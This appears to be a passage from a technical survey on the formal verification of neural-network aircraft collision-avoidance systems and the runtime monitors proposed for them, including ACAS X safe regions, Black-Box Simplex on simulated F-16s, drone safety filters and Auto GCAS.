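Julian and Kochenderfer also tried to include sensor error in the HorizontalCAS proof. They enlarged each cell by 5% of the intruder's range, or 500 feet for an intruder 10,000 feet away, before listing the possible advisories. The checks took about a hundred times longer, and the proof failed. In many cells, the network could give both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory had been, so in the model the network could alternate between them until a near midair collision (NMAC) occurred.

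This does not demonstrate a collision, because the model lets the error change every second to whatever value produces the worst advisory and combines that advisory with any position in the cell. A sensor with a steady bias would shift the intruder's apparent position in the same direction each time and would be much less likely to make the network alternate between advisories. Demonstrating a collision would require one starting state and one series of errors that bring the aircraft within 500 feet when run through the actual network, and the team reports no such case.

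The model fits an attacker who can supply a new false position every second better than it fits a faulty sensor, so the failure matters more for attacks than for ordinary noise. An attacker's false position could also be wrong by far more than 5%. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or applying the reversal rule here too, but they report no successful proof with either change.

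### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found collisions when they studied the 45 early ACAS Xu networks under favourable conditions: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

The search begins with every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. It divides these states into about 1.27 million pieces by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or converging vertically. For each piece, it reverses the equations of motion to find the exact set of states one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those states and keeps only the ones that would have produced the advisory that leads to the collision. The search continues backwards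 until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. If it reaches that distance, an ordinary encounter can end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

Bak and Tran keep the number of network runs finite by rounding the state before it enters the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. They then replay each collision on the original networks without rounding. Any collision that also occurs in the replay is a specific encounter that anyone can simulate. The search usually found one in less than a minute.

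In one case, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. Based on the published starting state, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. When the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network begins a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right for most of a minute, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft pass within 254 feet.

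The current ACAS Xu standard doesn't cover intruders as fast as 1,100 feet per second (about 650 knots). But in another collision, the intruder flies at 390 feet per second (231 knots) and the ownship at 111 (66 knots), which could easily be a light aircraft and a drone. Shortly before they collide, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

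The reversal rule would not have prevented the first of these collisions, because the network never reverses its advice. It also would not have blocked the change from left to right in the second, if that was the first reversal. It is unclear whether a Safety Net would have helped, because Bak and Tran ran the networks but not the tables. The collisions could come from the networks' errors or from faults already in the tables.

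Random simulation would probably have missed the slower case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 NMACs per 1.5 million encounters. In every NMAC, the intruder flew faster than 927 feet per second. They sampled the whole operating range evenly and did not model real traffic, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk in service.

### Why the verdicts differ

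Speed explains most of the contrast with HorizontalCAS. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the HorizontalCAS values of 200 and 185 feet per second, their method proved the rounded version of the early ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. Julian and Kochenderfer had the same result for smaller networks, using a different method. Bak and Tran found the collisions when they allowed the full range of speeds, which includes intruders many times faster than the ownship.

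Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for any intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second, provided the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200. The proof has a gap because it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can cover a combined 2,400 feet between checks, while the NMAC zone is only 1,000 feet across. They note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

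*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) does cover the time between updates. The team analysed the five early ACAS Xu networks that apply when both aircraft are at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder first appears 8,000 feet away, so in a head-on encounter the aircraft would meet in about six seconds. After 12 days of computation, the team had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, but only about 75% of those in which the intruder approached from the side. The remaining states are undecided, and the team did not search them for real collisions. To keep the calculation manageable, the team merged neighbouring sets of states whenever there were more than five, which made the bounds looser.

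In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proved the same five networks safe in all ten encounters they tried. The intruder was faster than the ownship in several of these, in one case nearly three times as fast, so a faster intruder does not by itself make a collision possible. Clavière and colleagues had left a quarter of the states undecided in side approaches. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute their success in these approaches to a more precise way of representing sets, but their aircraft also started at least 38,700 feet apart, which gave the networks far more time to act. They state that the ten cases are not meant to cover all possible encounters.

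| Study | Speeds in ft/s (ownship / intruder) | Starting states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 200 / 185 | All positions 80 s before loss of vertical separation, plus later arrivals | Proved, with at least 1,046 ft of separation |
| Clavière and colleagues, early ACAS Xu | 700 / 600 | All directions at 8,000 ft | 90.3% proved, the rest undecided |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, early ACAS Xu | Ten fixed pairs | Ten areas of 10,000 by 400 ft | All proved |
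| Bak and Tran, early ACAS Xu | 100–1,200 / 0–1,200 | All encounters from beyond 60,760 ft | Collisions found |

VerticalCAS remains a test case for these methods. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the ownship starts about 130 feet above a level intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for the next ten seconds. One program, CORA, proved that it would do so when descending at 19.5 feet per second, even if the pilot always chose the least helpful acceleration allowed. CORA found violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, while at 22.5 the result depended on the pilot's acceleration.

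These violations occur at least 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so they are not NMACs. They can also occur when the advisory is good. For example, an ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second will be within 100 feet after two seconds, even if the network advises a climb immediately and the pilot uses the strongest acceleration in the model.

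### From a stored map to a monitor

All these analyses run on the ground, but an aircraft could carry their results. Clavière and colleagues propose a monitor based on their map of proved and undecided starting states. When an intruder first comes within range, the monitor would look up the intruder's position and heading in the map. The network would handle the encounter if that starting state is proved, and a more robust controller would take over otherwise.

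The map would be small. At one bit for each of its 198,764 starting cells, it would fill 25 kB, and it would need only 1.6 MB even if the team split every cell as finely as their method allowed. But that covers only one pair of speeds, and a practical system would need a proof and a map for each range of speeds. The monitor would switch controllers at first detection, so it would not have to determine the last safe moment to intervene. But it would override the network in every undecided state, including those where the network would have avoided the intruder. The proposal also does not specify the more robust controller, and Clavière and colleagues did not build or test the monitor.

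A proof computed on the ground applies only to the software that the engineers analysed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues modelled the same networks and aircraft in two programs, NNV and nnenum, and in two of the ten encounters the programs produced different advisories at one step. In one of those encounters, the ownship's sideways position then differed between the programs by 243 feet on average and by up to 1,140 feet. Both sets of paths were safe, but the disagreement shows that a tiny numerical difference can change an advisory when two scores are nearly equal. Engineers would need to compute the map with the flight software's own arithmetic or leave a margin for such differences.

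A monitor could use Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis to determine how long the system may safely ignore an intruder, for example while it avoids another one. They removed all starting positions inside a circle around the ownship and tested whether the HorizontalCAS networks could still prevent an NMAC from the remaining positions. The proof succeeded with a circle that reaches 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship, about 4,800 feet to either side and 2,000 feet behind. It failed when the circle reached only 10,000 feet ahead. A monitor could therefore require the system to respond to an intruder before the intruder enters the larger circle.

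A reachable set could also help to detect false data, although none of these studies tried it. In the worked example, the intruder must be between 404.1 and 422.1 feet above the ownship after one second. If the next report places it 300 feet below, either the report is false or an aircraft has broken the assumed limits on its motion, and in both cases the proof no longer applies. This check would catch a sudden jump, but not a position that was false from the first report or one that drifted slowly enough to stay within the bounds every second. In those cases the monitor would look up the wrong cell and could find it marked as safe.

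## Formally proved safe regions used to check each advisory

A safe region is a formula that takes the aircraft's current positions and speeds and one proposed vertical advisory. If the formula holds, following the advisory cannot lead to an NMAC, given stated assumptions about the pilot and the intruder. The formula depends only on how the aircraft move, so it can check an advisory from any source, including a neural network. Engineers don't have to recompute it each time they retrain the network, as they do with a stored map of proved states. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory derived such formulas for ACAS Xa while the FAA was still developing it.

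### The slowest climb that complies

If the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot may climb faster or reach that rate sooner than necessary, so the ownship could follow infinitely many paths. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) reduces these to one, the slowest climb that still complies. If the intruder is more than 100 feet below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, it is also more than 100 feet below every other compliant path, and no near mid-air collision (NMAC) can occur.

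Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, s the closing speed, and h the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's. Let z(t) be the height the ownship has gained after t seconds on the slowest path, and let w be +1 for an upward advisory and −1 for a downward one. The advisory is safe if, at every future time t,

|r − s·t| > 500 ft  or  w·(h − z(t)) < −100 ft

The left-hand part holds when the aircraft are far enough apart horizontally. The right-hand part holds when the intruder is far enough below a climbing ownship, or far enough above a descending one. If v is the ownship's current vertical rate, u the advised rate and a the minimum acceleration, the height gained is

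z(t) = v·t + ½·w·a·t²  until the ownship reaches the rate u

z(t) = u·t − w·(u − v)²/2a  afterwards

Both vertical rates are relative to the intruder's.

A computer cannot test every future time separately, so the team derived an equivalent set of inequalities that do not contain t. Each covers one part of the path. If a climbing ownship will reach the advised rate before the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally, the inequality is

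h < u·(r − 500)/s − (u − v)²/2a − 100

Suppose two aircraft are in level flight, 4,500 feet apart and closing head-on at 400 feet per second. For a climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the right-hand side is 250 − 39 − 100, or 111 feet. The climb advisory passes the check if the intruder is less than 111 feet above the ownship, because the ownship has time to climb well past it. The advisory fails if the intruder is 2,000 feet above, because this version sets no upper limit on how fast the pilot may climb.

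The team used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the inequalities match the original condition and that the condition prevents an NMAC. The central step shows that an ownship starting inside the region and following the advisory stays inside it, however long the encounter lasts. The system may also switch at any time to another advisory that passes the check. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a method for generating the inequalities automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) still uses the model as a test case for proof methods, showing how a safety proof carries over from the original condition to the inequalities.

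The proof assumes that both aircraft's positions and velocities are known exactly, that both fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and that the intruder never changes its vertical rate. The example also assumes the pilot responds at once, whereas the ACAS X design allows five seconds, or three for a strengthened advisory. Another version of the region therefore allows for the pilot accelerating the wrong way before responding. With a three-second delay and a downward acceleration of up to a third of gravity, the ownship in the example could still be 76 feet below its starting altitude when the intruder comes within 500 feet. The climb then passes only if the intruder is more than 176 feet below, whereas with an immediate response it passes with the intruder up to 111 feet above.

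### What the check found in the ACAS X table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used the regions to check the advisory at each of the 648.6 billion points in a development version of the ACAS Xa table. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the check and another available advisory passed. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples. The remaining 97.7% includes both points proved safe and "unresolvable" points, where no available advisory passed.

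The 2016 study checked about 196 billion points at which the previous advisory was to take no action. Depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, about 15 billion were counterexamples, 10 to 13 billion were unresolvable, and the remaining 85% to 87% passed. These percentages are not probabilities of a safe outcome, because they weight every table point equally, however rare the encounter.

Many of the counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and strengthens it only if necessary, but the check required the first advisory to be safe forever. After the ACAS X developers objected, the team defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or can still be corrected in time. For a climb, the new check calculates the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach in the first few seconds. The advisory passes if either the strongest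 further climb from the lowest position or the strongest descent from the highest would be safe.

The team applied this check to all 648.6 billion points, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The check reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14% of the points. It could not resolve another 11 to 14 billion points, and about 98% passed.

In some counterexamples to the stricter check, the advisory itself creates the danger. In one, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is 600 feet above and descending at 1,500. If neither changes course, they will pass in 20 seconds with the ownship about 560 feet higher. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the ownship levels off, it gains only 68 feet, and the intruder descends to within about 32 feet of it. The system could still avoid this by issuing another advisory in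 time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was correcting it.

Elsewhere the table gives no advisory when the aircraft need one. In one case, they are seven seconds from meeting, and an advisory issued one second later leaves too little time for the pilot to respond. The safeable check also found advisories that no later advisory could correct. In one encounter, the intruder is 300 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table advises the ownship to maintain its own descent, but even the table's strongest descent advisory requires only 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to stay below the intruder. An immediate climb would avoid the NMAC.

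A Safety Net would reproduce all of these advisories because it treats the table as correct, whereas a safe region provides a standard independent of the table. The comparison covers only the table's own points, so it does not verify the whole system. In flight, ACAS Xa interpolates between those points, and Jeannin and colleagues show that the interpolated scores can favour an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point.

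### An intruder that manoeuvres

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the assumption that the intruder's vertical rate is constant. It models the encounter as a game in which the ownship chooses a vertical acceleration, and the intruder may then choose any vertical acceleration up to a limit c and change it any number of times. The ownship has data on the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so it must allow for the worst case.

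The formula stays the same because its heights and vertical rates were already relative to the intruder, but the pilot must respond more strongly. If the intruder can accelerate at up to c, the pilot must accelerate at a + c instead of a to keep the relative acceleration at a or more. With the VerticalCAS model's limit of an eighth of gravity for the intruder, an ordinary climb advisory requires three eighths of gravity instead of a quarter. Other versions of the proof allow the intruder to vary the closing speed, or accept advisories that are only safeable.

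Cleaveland and colleagues proved that at least one response that complies with a safe advisory avoids an NMAC, which is a weaker guarantee than Jeannin and colleagues' proof that every compliant response does. The weaker proof does not cover a pilot who complies by accelerating at the standard quarter of gravity. A shield based on it would therefore have to control the acceleration as well as the advisory, which is easier with an autopilot than with a crew.

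Some aircraft may also be unable to fly the proved strategy. Once the ownship reaches the advised rate, it keeps accelerating at c in case the intruder does the same. The model limits acceleration but not climb rate. At an eighth of gravity, ten seconds of this acceleration would add about 2,400 feet per minute to the climb rate.

### From a formula to a monitor

In flight, a monitor would check at each update whether the current state and the network's advisory satisfy the safe region's inequalities. If they do, it would pass the advisory to the pilot. If not, it would try the other advisories and substitute one that passes. Jeannin and colleagues proposed this arrangement for the ACAS X table in 2015. They also suggested penalising advisories not proved safe when optimising the table, or lowering the scores of such advisories in flight. They were discussing these options with the ACAS X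 developers and reported no trial of any of them.

The safeable region is more suitable for the monitor than the stricter one, which would cause more interventions by rejecting many of ACAS X's mild early advisories. Slides for *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* separate states in which the system can wait another step, whatever it advises now, from "critical" states, in which only the right advisory keeps a safe escape available. A monitor could therefore intervene only in critical states, leaving the network in control for as long as possible.

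In an unresolvable state, the monitor has no advisory that has been proved safe to substitute for the network's. It needs another rule, such as keeping the network's advisory or selecting the one with the greatest predicted separation, but neither would guarantee safety.

ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives these checks from the model used in the proof, so engineers do not have to write them by hand. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that the method starts with the condition that some run of the model could lead from the previous state to the new one. It then simplifies this condition into arithmetic on the old and new values and proves that the result preserves safety. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the example of one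 car following another. The resulting check always accepts full braking, but accepts any other acceleration only if the following car would still have room to stop.

A ModelPlex monitor can also check the model by comparing the latest measurements with the motion the model allows. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists this as one difference between ModelPlex and Simplex. If the intruder turns or the pilot fails to respond in time, the measurements no longer match the model and the check fails.

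By then the departure from the model has already happened. The monitor can apply the formula again to the new state, and if an advisory passes, the guarantee holds from then on, as long as the aircraft behave as the model assumes. But the departure may have left the ownship in an unresolvable state. The proof does not rule this out, because it does not cover the manoeuvre.

### Neural networks that failed the check

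Teuber and colleagues applied the formula to VerticalCAS networks before flight. They started with the safe region that assumes the pilot responds immediately, used ModelPlex to derive a check on a single decision, and searched for any input where a network's advisory would fail that check. The original proof covers what happens after each decision, so a network whose advisories always pass the check is safe for an encounter of any length.

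The networks had six layers of 45 nodes. The search covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, ownship vertical rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near mid-air collision (NMAC). Two of the eight networks in the results passed.

| Previous advisory (ft/min) | Result | Input regions with an unsafe advisory | Hours taken |
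|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

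Each input region is a part of the input space in which the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The regions vary in size, so their number does not show how likely a failure is. The results exclude the ninth network, which the system uses when the previous advisory was to take no action. They also exclude outputs of "clear of conflict", so "safe" means only that the other advisories never cause a collision, and a "safe" network may still fail to alert when it should.

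In one failure, the ownship has an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network reverses it to a descent at the same rate, leading to an avoidable NMAC six seconds later. Five of the six published examples with a level intruder are reversals. The rule that allows only one reversal would prevent these only if the system had already reversed. In the other example, the network continues a descent of 2,500 feet per minute when it should not. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures even in the two networks that had passed. For instance, one of them followed "do not climb" with an advisory to climb that led to an NMAC.

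Julian and Kochenderfer had used reachable sets to prove smaller VerticalCAS networks safe against intruders in level flight. Their result and that of Teuber and colleagues can both be correct, even apart from the difference in networks. The proof covers only states that can arise in an encounter starting 40 seconds out, while Teuber and colleagues tested every state in the region, including some that a network's own earlier advisories might have prevented. Those states could still arise if the system detected the intruder late or the intruder manoeuvred.

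The team also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The airship flew 30,000 simulated steps without a crash, but the check found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulation drew its gusts at random, so it was unlikely to produce the rare sequences that would have exposed these actions.

A monitor that used the same formula in flight would reject every unsafe advisory in the VerticalCAS results, because the search used that formula to identify them. But Teuber and colleagues present their method as an alternative to overriding a network in flight and did not run such a monitor, so their results do not show how often it would overrule the networks or how well its substitute advisories would work.

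### Uncertain and false positions

In practice, the monitor would have to work with imperfect measurements. Even the altitude reported by an intruder's transponder contains rounding errors, as Katz and colleagues note. Jeannin and colleagues left sensor uncertainty to future work, and neither Cleaveland and colleagues nor Teuber and colleagues include it, so none of these studies proves safety for a bounded measurement error. ModelPlex has an extension for systems that a controller can observe only partly, but it is a general method and not a proof about ACAS X.

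A monitor could allow for position errors by enlarging the NMAC zone, since the theorem holds for a zone of any size. To cover an altitude error of up to 75 feet, it would require 175 feet of vertical separation instead of 100. In the example with an immediate response, the climb would then pass only if the intruder appeared to be less than 36 feet above, instead of 111. Extra horizontal separation would cover range errors in the same way. Errors in vertical rate are harder to cover because their effect grows with time. An intruder that climbs 5 feet per second faster than measured will be 50 feet higher than predicted after ten seconds.

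Such margins give little protection against a falsified position. In the earlier example, false data place the intruder 300 feet below the ownship when it is 300 feet above, twelve seconds before their paths cross. At a closing speed of 400 feet per second, a climb at 1,500 feet per minute passes the check if the intruder is less than 130 feet above the ownship. The climb fails with the true position but passes by 430 feet with the false one, so even a 400-foot margin would not stop it.

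The same false position makes the monitor reject the correct advisory, a descent, and substitute an upward one. A monitor relying on the false position would do this even if the network had advised the descent using accurate data from another source.

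## Backup manoeuvres and safety filters on F-16 aircraft

A monitor based on a safe region has nothing to substitute when no available advisory passes its check. The Black-Box Simplex design avoids this by keeping a complete escape plan that the monitor has already checked. The aircraft follows the network's command only if a new plan beginning with that command also passes the check. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues described the design in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* and tested it on simulated groups of F-16 fighters.

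In the original Simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback will keep the system safe when it takes over from any state in which it might be needed. If the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, engineers can compute such a fallback by solving a standard matrix problem. There is no equally direct method for nonlinear systems such as a turning aircraft. Black-Box Simplex replaces the proof with a check in flight that uses no information about how the network or the fallback works.

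### One update at a time

At each update, the network reads the current state and proposes a single command. A planner adds further commands after it that should bring the aircraft to a condition it can safely stay in. The monitor simulates the whole sequence from the current state, or computes a reachable set if the motion is uncertain. If the sequence is safe throughout, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise, the old plan stays in place. In both cases, the aircraft executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes it. When only one command is left, the aircraft repeats it indefinitely.

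Suppose the stored plan is to turn left for ten seconds and then circle. The network proposes flying straight for one second, and the planner adds a right turn and a circle to the right. The simulated path is clear, so the aircraft flies straight, and the rest of the new plan replaces the stored one. A second later the network again proposes flying straight, but this time the planner finds no safe plan that begins that way. The monitor rejects the proposal, and the aircraft starts the stored right turn. If the planner can build a safe plan from the network's next command, the network regains control at that point.

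The planner can be a neural network and does not have to be correct, because the monitor rejects unsafe plans. It can also fail to answer, for example by entering an infinite loop, so Sheikhi and colleagues suggest a time limit on each component. They also suggest running the unproven components on separate hardware so that a crash does not stop the monitor. If the monitor's check runs late, the aircraft follows the stored plan, as it would if the check had failed. They warn that the design is poorly suited to systems where this happens often, because every timeout interrupts the mission.

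### Two theorems

A plan is "permanently safe" if the aircraft can follow it, then repeat its last command forever, and stay within the safety limits at every step under any disturbance within stated bounds. Under the safety theorem, the system stays within its limits regardless of what the network and the planner output, provided that the flight begins with a permanently safe plan stored and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans.

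The proof is by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start, by assumption. If it is permanently safe at a given update, the monitor either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan. The aircraft then flies the first command of that plan. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, because the definition covers every later step and every allowed disturbance. The next update therefore also begins with a permanently safe plan.

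A monitor that rejected every plan would satisfy this theorem, and the aircraft would fly its first escape plan forever. The second theorem, which Sheikhi and colleagues call transparency, gives three conditions under which the network keeps control at every step. Each of the network's commands must lead to a state from which a permanently safe plan exists. The planner must find a permanently safe plan that begins with the network's command whenever there is one, and the monitor must accept every such plan. Real planners will sometimes miss a safe plan, and a monitor that works with outer bounds will reject some safe plans, so an override doesn't prove that the network's command was unsafe.

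The starting plan has to be safe from only one state, so it is much easier to provide than a fallback proved safe from every state the network might reach. In collision avoidance, however, a safe plan must exist when the intruder first appears, so the theorem does not apply if the system detects the intruder too late to escape.

Each plan must also end in a way that stays safe indefinitely. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, Sheikhi and colleagues suggest ending with the aircraft flying in circles that do not intersect, which would give people time to intervene. In a separate study with ground robots, their monitor required every pair to stay a minimum distance apart throughout the plan. It also extended a line forward from each robot's final position in its direction of travel and required that no two lines cross. Aircraft would also need a minimum gap between the lines, because two aircraft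 flying in opposite directions on parallel tracks can pass very close to each other even if their lines never meet.

### Fifteen F-16s crossing a circle

The team behind the F-16 study built a collision avoidance system from imperfect logic encoded in neural networks. In their largest illustrated example, 15 aircraft start around a circle and fly across it, which gives 105 pairs that could collide. When the networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed in roughly a roundabout pattern, which nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, three times the horizontal limit for an NMAC.

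This traffic problem is much harder than the single-intruder encounters in the HorizontalCAS and ACAS Xu proofs, but it is easier in one important respect, because all the aircraft belong to the same system. The monitor checks a joint plan, and each aircraft then flies its part.

Sheikhi and colleagues also developed a version that blends the network's commands with the planner's, because switching the whole group to an escape plan over one bad command would be wasteful. They found that blending improved performance in the robot study, where both controllers were optimisers. One drew the robots towards their goals on the far side of a circle, and the other pushed them outwards to keep them apart.

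### What a false position breaks

The guarantee for a group of aircraft depends on an accurate state, an accurate model of motion and a plan that every aircraft follows.

An ordinary intruder does not share its plan, so the monitor would have to treat its manoeuvres as disturbances. An intruder that can accelerate sideways at 0.5 g could be about 800 feet to either side of its predicted position after ten seconds, and about 3,200 feet after twenty. A permanently safe plan would have to keep the ownship outside this widening area. If the intruder is at least as fast and agile as the ownship, no fixed plan can do that, for the same reason that Julian and Kochenderfer could not guarantee safety against a pursuer.

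A false position makes the state wrong but leaves the model and the shared plan intact. In the earlier example, false data place the intruder below the ownship instead of above. The network proposes a climb, the planner extends it into a plan to climb and then level off, and the monitor simulates the plan from the false position. The separation appears to grow, so the monitor accepts the plan and deletes the old one.

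If the monitor checked the deleted plan before the data became false, that plan remains safe as long as every aircraft follows the joint plan and moves as the model predicts, because its safety does not depend on later readings. The harm comes from replacing it, so a monitor could reject all new plans and keep the aircraft on the stored plan whenever a report falls outside the reachable set predicted from the last good state. Sheikhi and colleagues do not propose this, and it would fail if the reported position was false from the first report or drifted slowly enough to stay inside the predicted set.

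False data that make a safe plan look unsafe do much less damage. The monitor rejects the plan and the aircraft follows the stored one instead, losing only progress towards its destination.

### A backup controller tested on two drones

*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan) uses a backup controller that calculates each command from the current state, so it can react to wind, which a stored list of commands cannot do. At every update, the filter tests whether this controller could still bring the vehicles to safety within one second. The controller may never have to take over, because its purpose is to show that an escape still exists.

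The team tested the filter on two 700-gram quadrotors confined to a single vertical plane. The backup controller makes the drones move as if springs and friction connected them, so that they settle one metre apart both horizontally and vertically. In a small region around that arrangement, the backup keeps them safe indefinitely. Unlike the planner in Black-Box Simplex, the backup must be verified in this region before flight. The filter lets the drones leave the region as long as the backup could return them to it.

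Eight numbers describe the two drones: the horizontal speed, vertical speed and roll angle of each, and the horizontal and vertical distances between them. Because of small unmodelled forces, each number could take a range of values a moment later. The filter finds these ranges by simulating two linked copies of the equations, one for the highest values and one for the lowest. A single simulation of the linked copies gives an eight-dimensional box that contains every possible outcome.

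The filter calculates a safety margin at each of the box's 256 corners for nine moments in the coming second. It then picks the moment whose smallest margin is largest. If that smallest margin is positive, the backup can bring the drones to safety from their current state. Among the commands that do not reduce the margin too fast, the filter chooses the one closest to the primary system's command. The permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as the margin does. In the flight test, the margin could fall by 0.0027 per second when it was 0.03, but by only 0.0001 per second when it was 0.01. If no command meets the limit, the backup takes over.

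One pass usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds on a small computer aboard the drone, and the team ran the filter 100 times a second. Reachable sets can therefore be computed fast enough for flight, at least for this simple system. Computing time rises steeply with the number of vehicles, because each extra variable doubles the number of corners. Adding a third drone would bring the calculation to 13 variables and 8,192 corners.

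The primary system in the flight test was a conventional position controller that the team had deliberately made unsafe. About six seconds into the recorded run, it commanded both drones to fly to the same point. The filter kept them apart on either side of that point, and the margin fell towards zero without becoming negative.

The formal guarantee allows acceleration errors of at most 0.0001 metres per second squared, and only in the vertical direction. Over the one-second horizon, such an error would move a drone by 0.05 millimetres, far less than a light gust would. The filter worked in flight with real motors and delays, but those delays and any draughts may well have exceeded the bounds in the proof.

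The drones got their positions from motion-capture cameras, which are much more accurate than satellite navigation. The calculation also treats the measured state as exact, since both copies of the equations start from it. Mathematically, the copies could instead start from the two ends of an error range, which would cover a bounded position error. Llanes and colleagues did not test this. It would make the boxes larger from the start, so the filter would intervene earlier.

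### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Since autumn 2014, F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which automatically overrides the pilot to prevent a working aircraft from hitting terrain. The human pilot is the primary system, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path that this recovery would follow if it began now. It compares the path with a stored terrain map, to which it adds a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, Auto GCAS takes control and flies the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

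Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, called three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

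The developers had to choose how long the system should wait before intervening. They measured this by the time available, which is the number of seconds the recovery could still be delayed before the aircraft would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started the recovery when they were no longer comfortable. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds. They reasoned that an alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an activation with less time available would not count as a nuisance. The student's aircraft was losing at least 900 feet per second on average, and at that rate it would descend about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

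The requirements for Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

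Traffic is harder to avoid than terrain. Terrain is fixed and mapped, and the right response is nearly always to pull up. An altitude error of 300 feet would make Auto GCAS act too early or too late, but the aircraft would still climb. In the example of two crossing aircraft, an error in the intruder's altitude reversed the correct manoeuvre.

Auto ACAS, a related system for fighters, addresses collisions between aircraft and considers nine manoeuvres instead of one. A common approach when several manoeuvres are available is to wait until only one remains safe and then fly it. This minimises interference, but it depends on accurate predictions of both aircraft's paths and leaves no alternative if the intruder then turns.

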